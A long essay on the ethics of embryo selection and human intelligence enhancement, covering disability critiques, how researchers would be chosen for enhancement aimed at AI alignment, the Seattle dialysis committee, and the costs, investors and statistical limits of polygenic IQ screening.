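Wasserman and Asch (2006), in *The Uncertain Rationale for Prenatal Disability Screening*, propose that parents should aspire to "unconditional welcome". If a child develops diabetes, loving parents make caring for the condition part of raising the child, and Wasserman and Asch think parents should not reject such challenges in advance either. But a couple choosing among five embryos does not yet have a child to love, as the parents of a child with diabetes do.

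### A choice and its message

One standard reply is that people can choose against a disability for many reasons. A couple might fear that the strain would end their marriage, or know that they could not afford the care. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that a decision expresses a judgement only if nobody could be motivated to make the decision, or could rationally make it, without accepting the judgement. By this test, very few decisions about embryos express an insulting judgement about anyone.

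Buchanan and others compare ending a pregnancy because of a disability with ending one because a couple want three children and not four, which nobody thinks insults fourth children. Sparrow explains that being a fourth child does not make someone a particular sort of person, so the expressivist objection, that selecting against disability insults disabled people, seems to assume that having a disability does. Disability campaigners usually deny this and want others to see the person first. They could answer that other people treated them as a separate sort of person, as states did when they built institutions for disabled people but not for fourth children.

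Magnusson (2025) gives further rejoinders in *Disability, Relational Equality, and the Expressivist Objection*. One is that it matters what parents actually think, not just what they could think. A man may miss his uncle's birthday party for many innocent reasons, but they are irrelevant if he stayed away because he can't stand his uncle. Another is that actions can express something the person did not intend. An artist who burns a flag to make a point about modern nationalism cannot reasonably complain when people see an attack on their country.

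The reply about motives is weakest for institutions. A couple may have private reasons for testing, but a health service usually announces why it is paying for a test, so people with the condition do not have to guess its motive. Magnusson notes that American health systems often defend genetic testing by saying it will lead to fewer children with expensive medical needs.

Another standard reply is that preventing injuries does not insult people who are injured. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* compares embryo selection with vaccination and with taking folic acid in pregnancy to prevent defects of the spine and brain. Neither practice implies that people with the conditions it prevents are worth less, because the moral value of a life is different from its quality.

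Sparrow gives a series of cases that make this reply look even stronger. Almost everyone approves of surgery to stop a newborn's injury from becoming a disability. If that is acceptable, the same operation in the womb should be too, and so should a gene therapy with the same effect. Choosing an embryo without the faulty gene then looks like a small further step.

But embryo selection changes who is born. A vaccine protects a child who will exist anyway, whereas Wasserman and Asch point out that screening prevents disabilities only by preventing the birth of people who would have had them. The comparison with vaccination therefore cannot prove that embryo selection is harmless, though this difference does not show that selection insults anyone. Editing an adult volunteer's brain cells is much more like vaccination, because the same person exists before and after. Editing an embryo is harder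 to classify, since some people think that a changed genome makes a different person.

Even if selection expresses something unpleasant, critics still have to explain why that wrongs anyone. The philosopher Timothy Murphy argues that when other people avoid having disabled children, disabled people can still study, travel, form relationships and practise a religion. Magnusson answers that citizens can be wronged without losing any of these things. If a racist state had given Black people separate washrooms that were just as good and as numerous, the law would still have conveyed that they were inferior. He thinks a publicly funded screening programme can similarly deny people equal standing, whatever its designers intended.

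Magnusson does not apply this to every condition. Tay-Sachs disease causes great suffering and early death in any society, so parents' interest in avoiding it can outweigh the complaint. Achondroplasia, the most common cause of dwarfism, carries some medical risks, but many of its disadvantages come from stigma and poor accommodation. He thinks the state should stop supporting tests for conditions like achondroplasia and spend the money on reducing those disadvantages.

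### Deafness as a test case

How much a condition such as deafness harms someone can depend on other people. In the late nineteenth century, about one baby in 155 on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, was born deaf. Many hearing islanders knew sign language, and Magnusson reports that they generally saw deafness as a harmless difference. Deaf islanders therefore escaped much of the isolation they would have faced elsewhere.

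Some disadvantages would remain even there, since a deaf person could not hear music or a child laughing. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes replies that a condition can make someone worse off in one respect without making their life worse overall. Someone who never hears music may belong to a community with an expressive language of its own. Asch adds that people often confuse lacking an ability with losing one. Someone born deaf has not suffered the loss that a violinist suffers by going deaf at forty.

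Many members of the Deaf community, who capitalise the word to refer to a culture rather than a diagnosis, consider deafness part of who they are, so they may see a programme to prevent deafness as being against them too. Some even object to cochlear implants, which give deaf people a sense of sound, and a few critics have used the word "genocide".

Veit and colleagues quote Peter Singer's response that implants have no victims. He imagines a small ethnic group in which parents each decide independently that their children would be better off marrying into the majority. The group might disappear, but he argues that if we called this genocide, the word would lose its usual moral meaning.

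Singer is right about the word, but members of a shrinking community can still lose something. Islanders on Martha's Vineyard had good reason to learn to sign because they had so many deaf neighbours. If selection made deafness very rare, hearing people would have less reason to learn, and the remaining deaf people might become more isolated. The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock points out that prenatal screening spread in the United States while legal protection for disabled people improved. Asch found this unconvincing, because a decade after the Americans with Disabilities Act, disabled people were still much less likely to have jobs and often lost discrimination cases.

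Hearing parents can prefer a hearing child without believing that deaf people are inferior. A government that paid clinics to eliminate deafness would find it much harder to convince its deaf citizens that it did not consider them inferior.

### Low predicted intelligence as a test case

Selecting for intelligence differs from selecting against deafness in several ways, some of which weaken the expressivist objection. Suppose a couple choose between embryos with predicted IQs of 98 and 101. People with an IQ of 98 do not form a community, and most do not know their score. The couple may also be rejecting the embryo that would have become the cleverer child. *The “Smarter” Babies of Silicon Valley* (Stachura, 2026) cites an estimate that selection gains about three IQ points on average over choosing an embryo at random.

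Supporters of enhancement can also draw some support from Asch's own reasoning. She thought that having an ability can be good without its absence being bad, and one of her examples of such an absence was being "mystified by higher mathematics". So parents can hope for a child who is gifted at mathematics without pitying people who aren't.

Wasserman and Asch would prefer parents not to select at all. But they argue that if society allows selection, it should let parents test for any trait they care about, because allowing selection only against disabilities marks disabilities as uniquely terrible. By that reasoning, a clinic that offers predictions of height, IQ and musical ability stigmatises disabled people less than one that tests only for Down syndrome.

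History makes the message worse, however, if Magnusson is right that the meaning of a practice depends partly on its history. Few traits have a worse history than low intelligence. It was the old eugenicists' favourite reason for deciding that someone should not have children, and officials sterilised Carrie Buck on that ground. People with intellectual disabilities are also less able than most to answer in print when philosophers discuss whether parents should avoid having children like them.

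A Martha's Vineyard for people with low intelligence is harder to imagine in full. Officials could write simpler forms, employers could stop asking for degrees that a job does not need, and banks could explain their loans properly, which would remove some of the disadvantages of a low IQ. But a person with a severe intellectual disability would still struggle to manage money or medicines and might depend on someone else for protection. Asch's claim that an absence is only an absence is plausible for higher mathematics, but much less so for the ability to recognise that someone is cheating you.

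Selecting against severe intellectual disability therefore raises different problems from selecting for brilliance. Selecting against disability offers the child a larger benefit, but it singles out an identifiable group of people who have long been abused. Choosing an embryo with a predicted IQ of 130 instead of 115 doesn't insult any particular group, but the benefit to the child is less clear.

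### Useful, good for the person, or worth more

Someone who calls intelligence a good trait may mean that it is useful to others, that it improves the intelligent person's own life, or that it makes the person matter more. A surgeon's steady hands are very useful to her patients, but they may do little for her own happiness, and they don't make her matter more than other people or entitle her to an extra vote.

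| Claim about intelligence | Does the plan need it to enhance an adult volunteer? | Does it need it to choose a child? |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness: clever people can do things others need, such as solving alignment | Yes | Yes for the planners, though parents can ignore it |
| Welfare: being clever makes a person's own life go better | No, a volunteer may accept a sacrifice | Yes, or at least that it does not make the child's life worse |
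| Worth: clever people matter more than others | No | No |

The title of Sparrow (2016), *Human enhancement for whom?*, is a good question to ask about any enhancement. The enhancement-first proposal is mainly for the benefit of people other than the enhanced child. Its supporters can defend that by claiming that intelligence is useful, but parents also need the claim that it improves their daughter's welfare, because otherwise they would be giving her an ability for other people's benefit.

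That claim is weaker than it looks. Sparrow's 2007 paper goes through the theories of a good life that Savulescu considers. If a good life is a pleasant one, parents should worry less about IQ and more about brain chemistry, and choose the child likely to have the most serotonin. If a good life means getting what one wants, intelligence may help, but so would very modest desires, and parents might do better to select against ambition and curiosity. Intelligence matters for its own sake only if a good life includes goods such as understanding and achievement. That is a reasonable view, but people disagree about what else a good life includes.

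Stachura objects that a high IQ does not guarantee success or happiness. But parents do not need a guarantee, and people with higher scores tend to live longer and earn more. This supports the claim about welfare for modest increases in IQ, but it is almost no evidence about how a child with Benson-Tilsen's target IQ of 205 would fare.

No version of the plan needs the claim that more intelligent people have greater worth. A supporter can believe that one brilliant researcher might save the world and that this researcher has the same worth as a man who cannot read. So critics are mistaken when they treat every preference for intelligence as contempt for the less intelligent. Teaching children to read, for example, does not insult adults who can't. Veit and colleagues are also right that someone can ask whether a condition makes a life go better or worse without devaluing the people who have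 it.

But critics have good reasons to doubt that people keep the claims apart. Galton's phrase "civic worth" combined usefulness and worth. Savulescu's principle is about which child will have the best life, but he called his paper "Why We Should Select the Best Children", as though the child with the best life were also the best child. Ball (2026), in *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, quotes the slogan "Have your best baby" from Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos. A sample profile from the company includes a predicted IQ. Customers can decide whether "best" means healthiest, happiest or most impressive. Ball thinks parents who decline the test may come to look irresponsible.

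Doctors and counsellors do not always make the distinction either, although their job requires equal respect for patients. Magnusson cites David Klein's review of survey data, which found disparaging views of disabled people throughout health care education, practice and research. That evidence concerns disability, not IQ, but nothing suggests that embryo companies or their customers would be more careful. Malcolm and Simone Collins told the *Wall Street Journal* that they wished the tests could also predict grit, ambition and curiosity, and Stachura notes that they did not mention kindness. Yudkowsky's comparison of ordinary children to "crippled" ones also makes it harder to believe that enthusiasts are talking only about usefulness.

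Buchanan says that people try to prevent disabilities because they value those who have them. One way to test this claim is to see what else they fund. Asch complained that the Human Genome Project, a public effort expected to cost three billion dollars, was supposed to lead to treatments but had mostly led to tests that helped parents avoid having affected children. Her complaint is now out of date for cystic fibrosis, since new drugs have greatly improved many patients' lives. People with intellectual disabilities have seen much less progress. Supporters of enhancement would be more convincing if they also funded research and services for them.

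The fear of extinction makes it harder to value intelligence without ranking people by it. When vaccine is scarce, hospitals may give it to nurses first, and few people conclude that nurses matter more than their patients, because people understand that the nurses are needed and that the shortage will end. The enhancement-first proposal could take decades. If enhanced people received the best schools, doctors and protection for that long because humanity needed them, they and everyone else might come to believe that enhanced people deserved better treatment.

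## Choosing people for enhancement by intelligence and character

People could start to believe that the enhanced deserve better treatment as soon as somebody decides whom to enhance. Suppose a programme treats only consenting adults, has room for very few, and picks able, altruistic researchers who might solve alignment. Critics would say it has ranked people and rewarded those at the top.

Places would be especially scarce for brain emulation. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), the AI safety researcher davidad, Anders Sandberg and others discuss scanning alignment researchers' brains and running the copies at high speed. Davidad estimated that scanning one brain over ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes costing $120 billion, or about $3 billion of X-ray equipment if a cheaper method worked. On those figures, a second brain would take another decade or twice as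 many machines, so somebody would have to decide whose brain to scan first.

### What proponents look for

Supporters of the enhancement-first proposal have said more about the kind of people they want than about how they would find them. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* lists the virtues he hopes to increase: philosophical problem-solving ability, creativity, wisdom, taste, memory, speed, cleverness, understanding and judgement. IQ tests measure speed and memory fairly well, but not wisdom or taste.

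Yudkowsky and Soares also care about character, so they want people who are already "visibly altruistic and charitable". In their appeal to biologists on the If Anyone Builds It website, they add that some very smart people are very altruistic, and that humans "seem to have a chance" of telling who is actually kind and who is somewhat sociopathic. Their plan depends on getting this judgment right, but they make only a modest claim that people can.

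Supporters disagree about how many people to enhance. Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen want a large number of enhanced researchers. But one supporter of enhancing embryos guesses that peak intelligence matters much more than the number of geniuses, because somebody has to understand how to steer a superintelligence, and adding people helps little with a problem whose solutions nobody can check. If that is right, a programme for adults should spend all its money on its one or two best candidates, and a small difference in rank would decide whether a candidate was enhanced at all.

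### Surgeons and astronauts

The critics' argument runs roughly like this:

1. The programme ranks people by intelligence.
2. It gives the people at the top a lasting advantage over everyone else.
3. Giving people a lasting advantage because of their rank treats them as worth more.
4. So the programme treats the people it chooses as worth more than the people it rejects.

The usual reply is that employers already select people this way. Hospitals choose surgeons for their skill, and space agencies choose astronauts for their health, calm and technical ability. People don't generally conclude that the rejected applicants matter less, and a surgeon who needs a new kidney joins the same waiting list as the hospital's cleaners. The programme's organisers could likewise say that they choose people for their usefulness and make no claim about their worth.

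This is a good reply to the argument as it stands, because the same argument would make medical schools objectionable too. Critics therefore have to show that enhancement differs from a skilled job in some way that matters.

Permanence alone does not set enhancement apart from medical training, which also lasts for life and usually makes the person richer. But an enhanced researcher might help invent the next enhancement and be the obvious person to try it on, while a surgeon's training gives her no such advantage. An emulated researcher could run faster each time computers improved. A small difference between two applicants could therefore become enormous once one of them is chosen.

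The position's influence is a more serious difference. A surgeon operates on one patient at a time, usually with the patient's agreement, and the hospital can suspend her, whereas people who design a superintelligence would be acting for everyone alive. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge on If Anyone Builds It that any group of people can have "principal-agent problems", which arise when people acting for others have their own interests. They write that these problems matter much more in a group tasked with creating superintelligence.

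Democracies usually fill positions of such power through elections or appointments by elected officials, not by examination, because being good at a job does not give anyone the right to rule. One can accept that the ablest people should do the research and still deny that they should decide whether to build the machine. But these roles would be hard to keep separate if only the enhanced researchers could understand their solution, because elected officials would have to take their word for it.

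### Choosers who resemble the chosen

People in AI safety would probably do much of the selecting, and some already consider themselves suitable candidates. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* calls that community one of the world's best candidates to "be the first to ride each wave" of intelligence amplification, and its members "exactly the kind of people to reap the benefits". Another supporter expected that, if included in the first batch of emulated people, they would try to upload many rationalists in the second. PELTIV, the scoring system that rewarded high IQs, also came from a movement whose members already admired intelligence.

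None of this proves bad faith. Surgeons also choose surgeons, because they know most about surgery. But people who select for a trait they are proud of can easily mistake their own habits for signs of it. A rationalist might be impressed by a candidate who attaches probabilities to everything, and overlook an equally careful thinker who has never read LessWrong.

Even a sincere attempt to choose good philosophers could produce an unrepresentative group. One participant in an online debate about emulation pointed out that philosophical competence correlates strongly with atheism, so a group chosen for it would contain far too many atheists. Billions of religious people might reasonably object to such a group choosing the values of a superintelligence, however clever its members were.

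Other professions have ways of limiting this bias. Some orchestras audition musicians behind a screen, so that the judges hear only the playing. Outsiders can judge surgeons by counting how many of their patients die. Both methods depend on having some performance to judge.

### Testing for ability and kindness

Alignment has no such performance yet. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people today cannot tell whether they have solved the problem, the selectors could not recognise a solution even if a candidate gave them one. They would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as mathematical ability or results in neighbouring fields.

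That evidence has some value. Someone who cannot follow a difficult proof is unlikely to solve alignment, and universities hire philosophers without being able to check whether their theories are true. The programme could also measure how well candidates know when they are likely to be wrong, one of the abilities that Yudkowsky and Soares value most. It could ask them for hundreds of predictions, with a probability for each, and see whether the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. But someone who is well calibrated about elections can still be wildly overconfident about superintelligence.

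Kindness is harder to test because a candidate has a reason to fake it. Sam Bankman-Fried promised to give away nearly all his money and became effective altruism's most famous donor, but in 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud. Choosing people who are visibly kind also favours the kinds of goodness that selectors happen to see. They might notice a researcher who donates half her salary and overlook one who spends every evening caring for her father.

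Most people behave well partly because others can hold them to account. The selectors would observe candidates with ordinary amounts of power and try to predict how they would behave with far more.

A programme could protect itself by choosing more people. *A world of competing human emulations* recommends emulating more than ten people, so that if some turn out to be "evil sociopaths" the others can band together and enforce norms. Suppose one in 50 people who pass the screening is dangerous. A programme that chooses one researcher then has a 2% chance of choosing a dangerous one. If it chooses ten, the chance of at least one being dangerous rises to about 18%, but that person would nearly always have eight or nine decent colleagues.

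This arithmetic assumes that the selectors' mistakes are independent of each other. If a certain kind of confident manipulator charms them, they may well choose several. The colleagues also have to notice the danger and be strong enough to stop it, which may be hard if the dangerous person is the cleverest of the ten. The remedy also conflicts with the view that a few top minds matter more than numbers, because money spent on the tenth researcher could have gone to the best one.

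### The Seattle committee

In the early 1960s, a committee in Seattle had to choose which patients with kidney failure would receive life-saving dialysis, and it judged them by their character and usefulness. The doctor Belding Scribner had made the fatal disease treatable by finding a way to connect patients to an artificial kidney repeatedly, but the city's new dialysis centre had only three machines, enough for about nine patients.

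The county medical society asked seven unpaid citizens to choose among the patients whom doctors considered medically suitable. The journalist Shana Alexander (1962) reported in *Life* magazine that the members, who were anonymous, were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. One of the doctors who briefed them admitted, "We really dumped it on them." The members talked about drawing straws but decided to consider each patient's age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, wealth, emotional stability, education, occupation and "future potential".

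Shana Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had two places for five patients. The housewife said that if the committee was looking for potential service to society, a chemist and an accountant had the best education. The surgeon took a small businessman's active role in his church as a sign of moral strength. The labour leader thought a patient's widow would find a new husband more easily with three children than with six. A woman from Walla Walla could not afford to move her family to Seattle for the treatment. The committee chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children.

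The committee never decided whether to choose the patient who would contribute most or the one whose death would leave the largest burden. These aims often conflicted, since a prosperous man might contribute more but leave his family well provided for. Shana Alexander concluded that a sensible applicant would father many children, throw away all his money, and fall ill when few other people were dying of the same disease. According to Governing, the committee accepted 10 of the first 17 patients it considered, and the other seven died.

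David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier made the best-known attack in a 1967 law review article. *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford 2010) quotes their complaint that the committee measured people by a "middle-class suburban value system". They wrote that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". They were unsure which rule would be best, but they preferred any of the alternatives they considered to improvised comparisons of social worth.

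The members were not unusually prejudiced or careless. Several doubted their right to choose, and the state official complained that they were making life-or-death decisions almost by intuition. Such standards also had influence outside Seattle. According to the *Harveian Oration 2025*, the British dialysis pioneer Stanley Shaldon thought that the patients best suited to long-term treatment had a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and sufficient income. The Seattle members were meant to be a cross-section of society, unlike the people who would probably choose enhanced researchers, yet they still took familiar kinds of respectability as evidence of character. So adding a minister and a trade unionist to an enhancement panel would not be enough to make its judgements fair.

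The committee stopped choosing patients in 1971, when there was enough money to treat everyone whom doctors referred. The next year, Congress extended public insurance to most patients with kidney failure. Official bodies have been wary of choosing patients by social worth ever since. *Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation* quotes one set of American rules for allocating a scarce Covid drug. The rules forbid "judgments that some people have greater 'social value' than others".

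### A task or a benefit

Seattle's selection of dialysis patients is a bad precedent for choosing people by their character, but dialysis has a different purpose from a job such as surgeon or astronaut. Dialysis was for the patient's benefit, and the centre would have treated every suitable patient if it had owned enough machines. A space agency with unlimited rockets would still not employ everyone as an astronaut. A useful test of an enhancement programme is therefore whether its organisers would still select people if the shortage ended.

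Enhancement fits both descriptions. The programme would choose people to work as alignment researchers, as a hospital chooses surgeons. But many of its supporters also think intelligence is good for the person who has it, and would gladly offer enhancement to everyone if it were cheap and safe. To that extent, the people they turn away miss out on a benefit, as the chemist and the accountant did, although going without enhancement would not kill them.

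How much enhancement benefits the recipient would also change over time. Volunteers for the first edits to the adult brain would take a large risk for an uncertain gain, and choosing them would be more like choosing test pilots. The banker on the Seattle committee eased his conscience by saying similarly that "we are picking guinea pigs for experimental purposes". According to Sanford, even Sanders and Dukeminier granted that broad discretion was perhaps justified while dialysis was experimental, but they thought justice required a fair and open procedure once it worked. By that standard, reserving enhancement for useful people would become harder to defend as the treatment improved.

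Hospitals do sometimes consider usefulness. Sanford describes draft guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control on sharing out ventilators in an influenza pandemic. It rejects judging people by their overall worth to society, but treats priority for health workers as a separate question, because saving a nurse may also save her patients. It calls this priority "highly controversial" and says it needs good evidence that it is necessary and will be effective. Choosing researchers for alignment ability is similarly narrow, but choosing them for general intelligence or overall goodness is much closer to what the Seattle committee did.

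The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019), in *Meaning, medicine, and merit*, tries to explain what would be wrong with giving priority to patients who are more useful to society, even when need and cost are equal. In one survey he cites, 87% of people strongly disagreed with giving higher priority to those who contribute more to society, but he finds this objection hard to justify. Suppose a hospital can treat either Arkady or Baruq, who would benefit equally, but treating Arkady would also help Cathy and Desmond. Tossing a coin seems fair to Arkady and Baruq, but it ignores the interests of Cathy and Desmond.

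Mogensen concludes that the problem with putting productive patients first is what it would express. In a country like Britain, where everyone has a claim to public health care, access to it is a sign of equal citizenship. Many people there also believe that the talented deserve larger rewards. If the health service gave productive patients priority, it would look as if it were rewarding merit, and would suggest that some citizens deserve care more than others. Like Magnusson, Mogensen thinks a policy can carry such a message without anyone intending it.

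He adds that such objections "don't travel", because they depend on what a good means in a particular society. Few people would mind if a donor chose to help a medical student rather than an English student because doctors do more good. No country treats brain enhancement as something it owes every citizen, so at present a privately funded programme could choose people for their usefulness without sending the message Mogensen describes. That would change if enhancement became an ordinary part of health care.

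However, his theory also gives critics of enhancement a new argument. Mogensen thinks that a practice can take on the meaning of a more famous one that it resembles. His example is a cartoon of a finance minister that looks like Goya's painting of Saturn eating his son. Viewers will see a politician devouring the people he ought to protect, even if the artist meant only to draw a monster. A programme that gave adults IQ tests and improved the brains of the top scorers would similarly resemble the old eugenicists' rankings. Even if its organisers explained that they were interested only in usefulness, many people would still see a ranking of human beings. The organisers could reduce the resemblance by choosing a different selection rule.

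### Ten candidates for three places

Ten researchers apply for three places in a hypothetical programme. The selectors know each applicant's score out of 100 on a reasoning test, and how many of their results other alignment researchers have built on. They could choose the three applicants with the highest scores, the three with the most such results, or three by lottery from everyone who scored at least 75 and has at least one such result.

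| Candidate | Test score | Results others have built on | Chosen by test score? | Chosen by record? | Chance in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 98 | 1 | Yes | No | 43% |
| Ben | 95 | 4 | Yes | No | 43% |
| Chloe | 94 | 0 | Yes | No | None |
| Dev | 91 | 7 | No | Yes | 43% |
| Emma | 90 | 0 | No | No | None |
| Farid | 88 | 9 | No | Yes | 43% |
| Grace | 86 | 3 | No | No | 43% |
| Hugo | 83 | 5 | No | Yes | 43% |
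| Ines | 79 | 2 | No | No | 43% |
| Jack | 74 | 0 | No | No | None |

The test-score rule rejects Farid, who has done the most for the field, and accepts Chloe, who has not yet produced anything others have used. It also ranks people on a scale that applies to everyone. A bus driver who hears about the programme may wonder what she would have scored and feel ranked below Chloe. The rule doesn't logically imply that Chloe is worth more, but it is the easiest of the three to read that way. Its only good defence would be evidence that the test predicts success in alignment, and nobody can yet define success well enough to collect that evidence.

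Choosing by record implies much less about anyone's worth. Farid's nine results show that he is good at a particular kind of work, and the bus driver has no rank in alignment research. But the rule favours people who have had opportunities. Chloe may be 23, or may have spent five years in a job that left no time for research. Enhancement could also look like a prize for Farid's past work, which is the message about merit that worries Mogensen. The programme could make that less likely by treating the place as an appointment with duties and saying openly that it is betting on what Farid will do next.

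The lottery treats the seven people who qualify as having equal claims. It still ranks people to some extent, since Chloe, Emma and Jack have no chance, but it avoids fine distinctions that the evidence may not support. However, the three people with the best records average seven results each, while the seven in the lottery average 4.4. Compared with choosing those three, drawing lots would reduce the programme's output by more than a third on average if future work exactly matched past work, and would not reduce it if past results had no predictive value.

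When the aim is to prevent human extinction, everyone else is in the position of Cathy and Desmond, with a large stake in who gets the places. Fairness to seven applicants would be a poor reason to risk passing over Farid.

A better reason for the lottery is that it limits the selectors. They could not fill the places with their friends, and a charming manipulator who passed the screening would have only a 43% chance of getting in. Venice mixed lotteries with voting when it elected its doge, partly to stop powerful families from fixing the result. The more power the enhanced researchers would have, the more useful this protection becomes.

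Under any of these rules, seven of the ten candidates are rejected. They could reasonably accept that the three who are chosen need laboratories, computers and time to think. But the work would not require giving the chosen candidates extra votes or priority for a kidney transplant. If the programme's supporters asked for such privileges, the comparison with surgeons would no longer support their case.

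## Unequal access: who pays, who gains and who is in the room

The researchers in that hypothetical programme would get their enhancement free, but parents who want embryo selection have to buy it. Critics call it a product for the rich, and some also say its promoters associate with racists. The first complaint matters more if the advantage parents can buy is large.

### What parents can buy

Nucleus Genomics launched its embryo service in June 2025 at $5,999, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. In November 2026, *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) still gave the price as about $6,000, on top of the cost of IVF. Parents send the company DNA data for up to 20 embryos and get a score for each. Nucleus says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, body mass index, hair colour, eye colour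 and intelligence (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, 2026).

Nucleus's main rival in predicting IQ is Herasight. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, whose author discloses conflicts of interest, estimates that selecting embryos with Herasight's predictor adds 6 to 9 IQ points. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Herasight charged up to $50,000. Two older companies are more cautious. Orchid says that it does not screen for IQ, though it does screen for intellectual disabilities and autism. Genomic Prediction tests only for health, but when Nucleus entered the market, parents could forward Genomic Prediction's raw data to Nucleus and get an IQ estimate.

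For many couples, IVF costs more than the test. One cycle in the United States commonly costs $15,000 to $20,000, and many insurers do not pay for it. About 96,000 American babies were born through IVF in 2023, or 2.6% of all births, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Most of their parents needed IVF to have a child, but the companies also want customers who have no medical need for it. *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) describes advertising for this "elective IVF". Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, accuses companies like Herasight of pressing parents to help their children compete from the start of life.

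In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility doctors, advised that polygenic screening was not ready for patients and that choosing traits such as intelligence and height was outside the scope of reproductive medicine. The evidence for screening against disease, the companies' more respectable selling point, is also thin. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores, found that embryos from the same couple usually differed only modestly. The behavioural geneticist Eric Turkheimer calls Nucleus and Orchid "new eugenics companies", according to Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies*. Kian Sadeghi, who founded Nucleus, replies that by "best" he means using science to reduce the risk of disease.

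### The investors and the companies that closed

Critics are right that some of the people who fund AI also fund enhancement. Peter Thiel, an early backer of DeepMind and of Yudkowsky's institute, runs Founders Fund, which led the first investment in Nucleus Genomics, of $3.5 million. Nucleus has since raised more than $32 million, according to its press release *Nucleus Upgrades Preview, The First True Glimpse of Your Future Child*. Preventive, which hopes to edit embryos, started in 2025 with $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI, his husband Oliver Mulherin, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Mother Jones also names Marc Andreessen and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, among the backers of genetic optimisation.

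Mother Jones, citing a market research firm, reports that investors put $36.5 billion into such startups in 2024. That is hard to believe, because it is nearly 600 times what Nucleus and Preventive have raised together. The firm was probably measuring a much wider market.

The editing companies have struggled. Bootstrap Bio, which made intelligence a key part of its pitch, ran out of money. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026. Its co-founder Cathy Tie blamed "co-founder conflict" and started another company, Origin Genomics. If billionaires were desperate to pay for enhanced babies, they would probably have kept Bootstrap Bio in business.

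Preventive and Manhattan Genomics both said that they wanted only to prevent disease, but very few American couples need editing for that, because most carriers of a genetic disease can pick an unaffected embryo. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who would pass the disorder to every embryo. There are more such couples in other countries, and some women produce so few embryos that doctors might want to repair one. But a dozen births a year would not repay $30 million, so it is reasonable to ask what else investors expect the companies to sell.

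### How much selection can do

Suppose parents choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. Their expected gain over picking an embryo at random is roughly

gain = c(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the polygenic score predicts, from 0 for a useless predictor to 1 for a perfect one. The formula halves R² because the scores of embryos from one couple vary only half as much as those of unrelated people. The multiplier c(n) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of n random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean, on average. It is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

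*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) simulated embryos from the DNA of real adults, using a score that predicted 4.3% of the variation in IQ. For five embryos, the usual number from one cycle, the formula gives 1.16 × 15 × √0.0215, or about 2.6 points, close to the 2.5 points that newspapers often quote from the study. For ten embryos it gives 3.4 points, a little more than the 3 points in the simulations.

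Making more embryos helps surprisingly little. Karavani and colleagues wrote that 1,000 embryos would give only about 1.7 times the gain from ten, but they used a rough approximation. With the exact multiplier for 1,000 embryos, about 3.24, the gain is 2.1 times as large, or about 7 IQ points.

Parents also can't count on getting the average gain. Karavani and colleagues considered a much better score, one that predicts 15% of the variation, used to choose among ten embryos from average parents. The chosen child would have an expected IQ of about 106, but the likely range would be 88 to 125, with about a one in four chance of being below average. They also examined large families whose children had grown up. *Questions and answers on our paper* reports that the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of those families.

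### The 14-point claim

In September 2026 Nucleus announced a model that it said could find a gap of about 14 IQ points between embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports, from the company's technical document, that 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. The best embryo is expected to beat the average one by about 7.2 points, which is half the gain many people would take the announcement to mean for their child. With five embryos, the gap between highest and lowest falls to 10.8 points. The score predicts about 19% of the variation.

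The company's numbers agree with the formula. The lowest of ten embryos falls as far below the average as the highest rises above it, so the gap between them should be twice the gain, or 2 × 1.54 × 15 × √0.095, which is about 14.2. But parents who did not buy the test would be choosing at random, not deliberately picking the worst embryo.

To gain 14.3 points over the average with this score, a couple would need nearly 600 embryos. With ten embryos, they would need a score that predicted about 77% of the variation, which is close to the most that genes could explain on the higher estimates. With five, no score would be enough, because it would have to predict more than 100% of the variation.

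| Share of IQ variation the score predicts | Gain over the average, five embryos | Gain over the average, ten embryos | Best against worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% (the 2019 study) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 19% (Nucleus, 2026) | 5.4 | 7.1 | 14.2 |
| 33% (an older estimate of what common variants explain) | 7.1 | 9.4 | 18.8 |
| 80% (everything genetic, on a high estimate) | 11.0 | 14.6 | 29.2 |

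The 19% is the more doubtful number. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British research database, but nobody has followed children selected this way to see how they turn out. Komando cites an outside analysis that put the advantage over an average embryo at about 5 points. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimated an upper bound of 6 points from ten embryos. By the formula, those estimates correspond to scores that predict 9% to 14% of the variation. The row for 33% uses the figure in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an older analysis that treated a gain of about 9 points from ten embryos as the ceiling for this kind of score.

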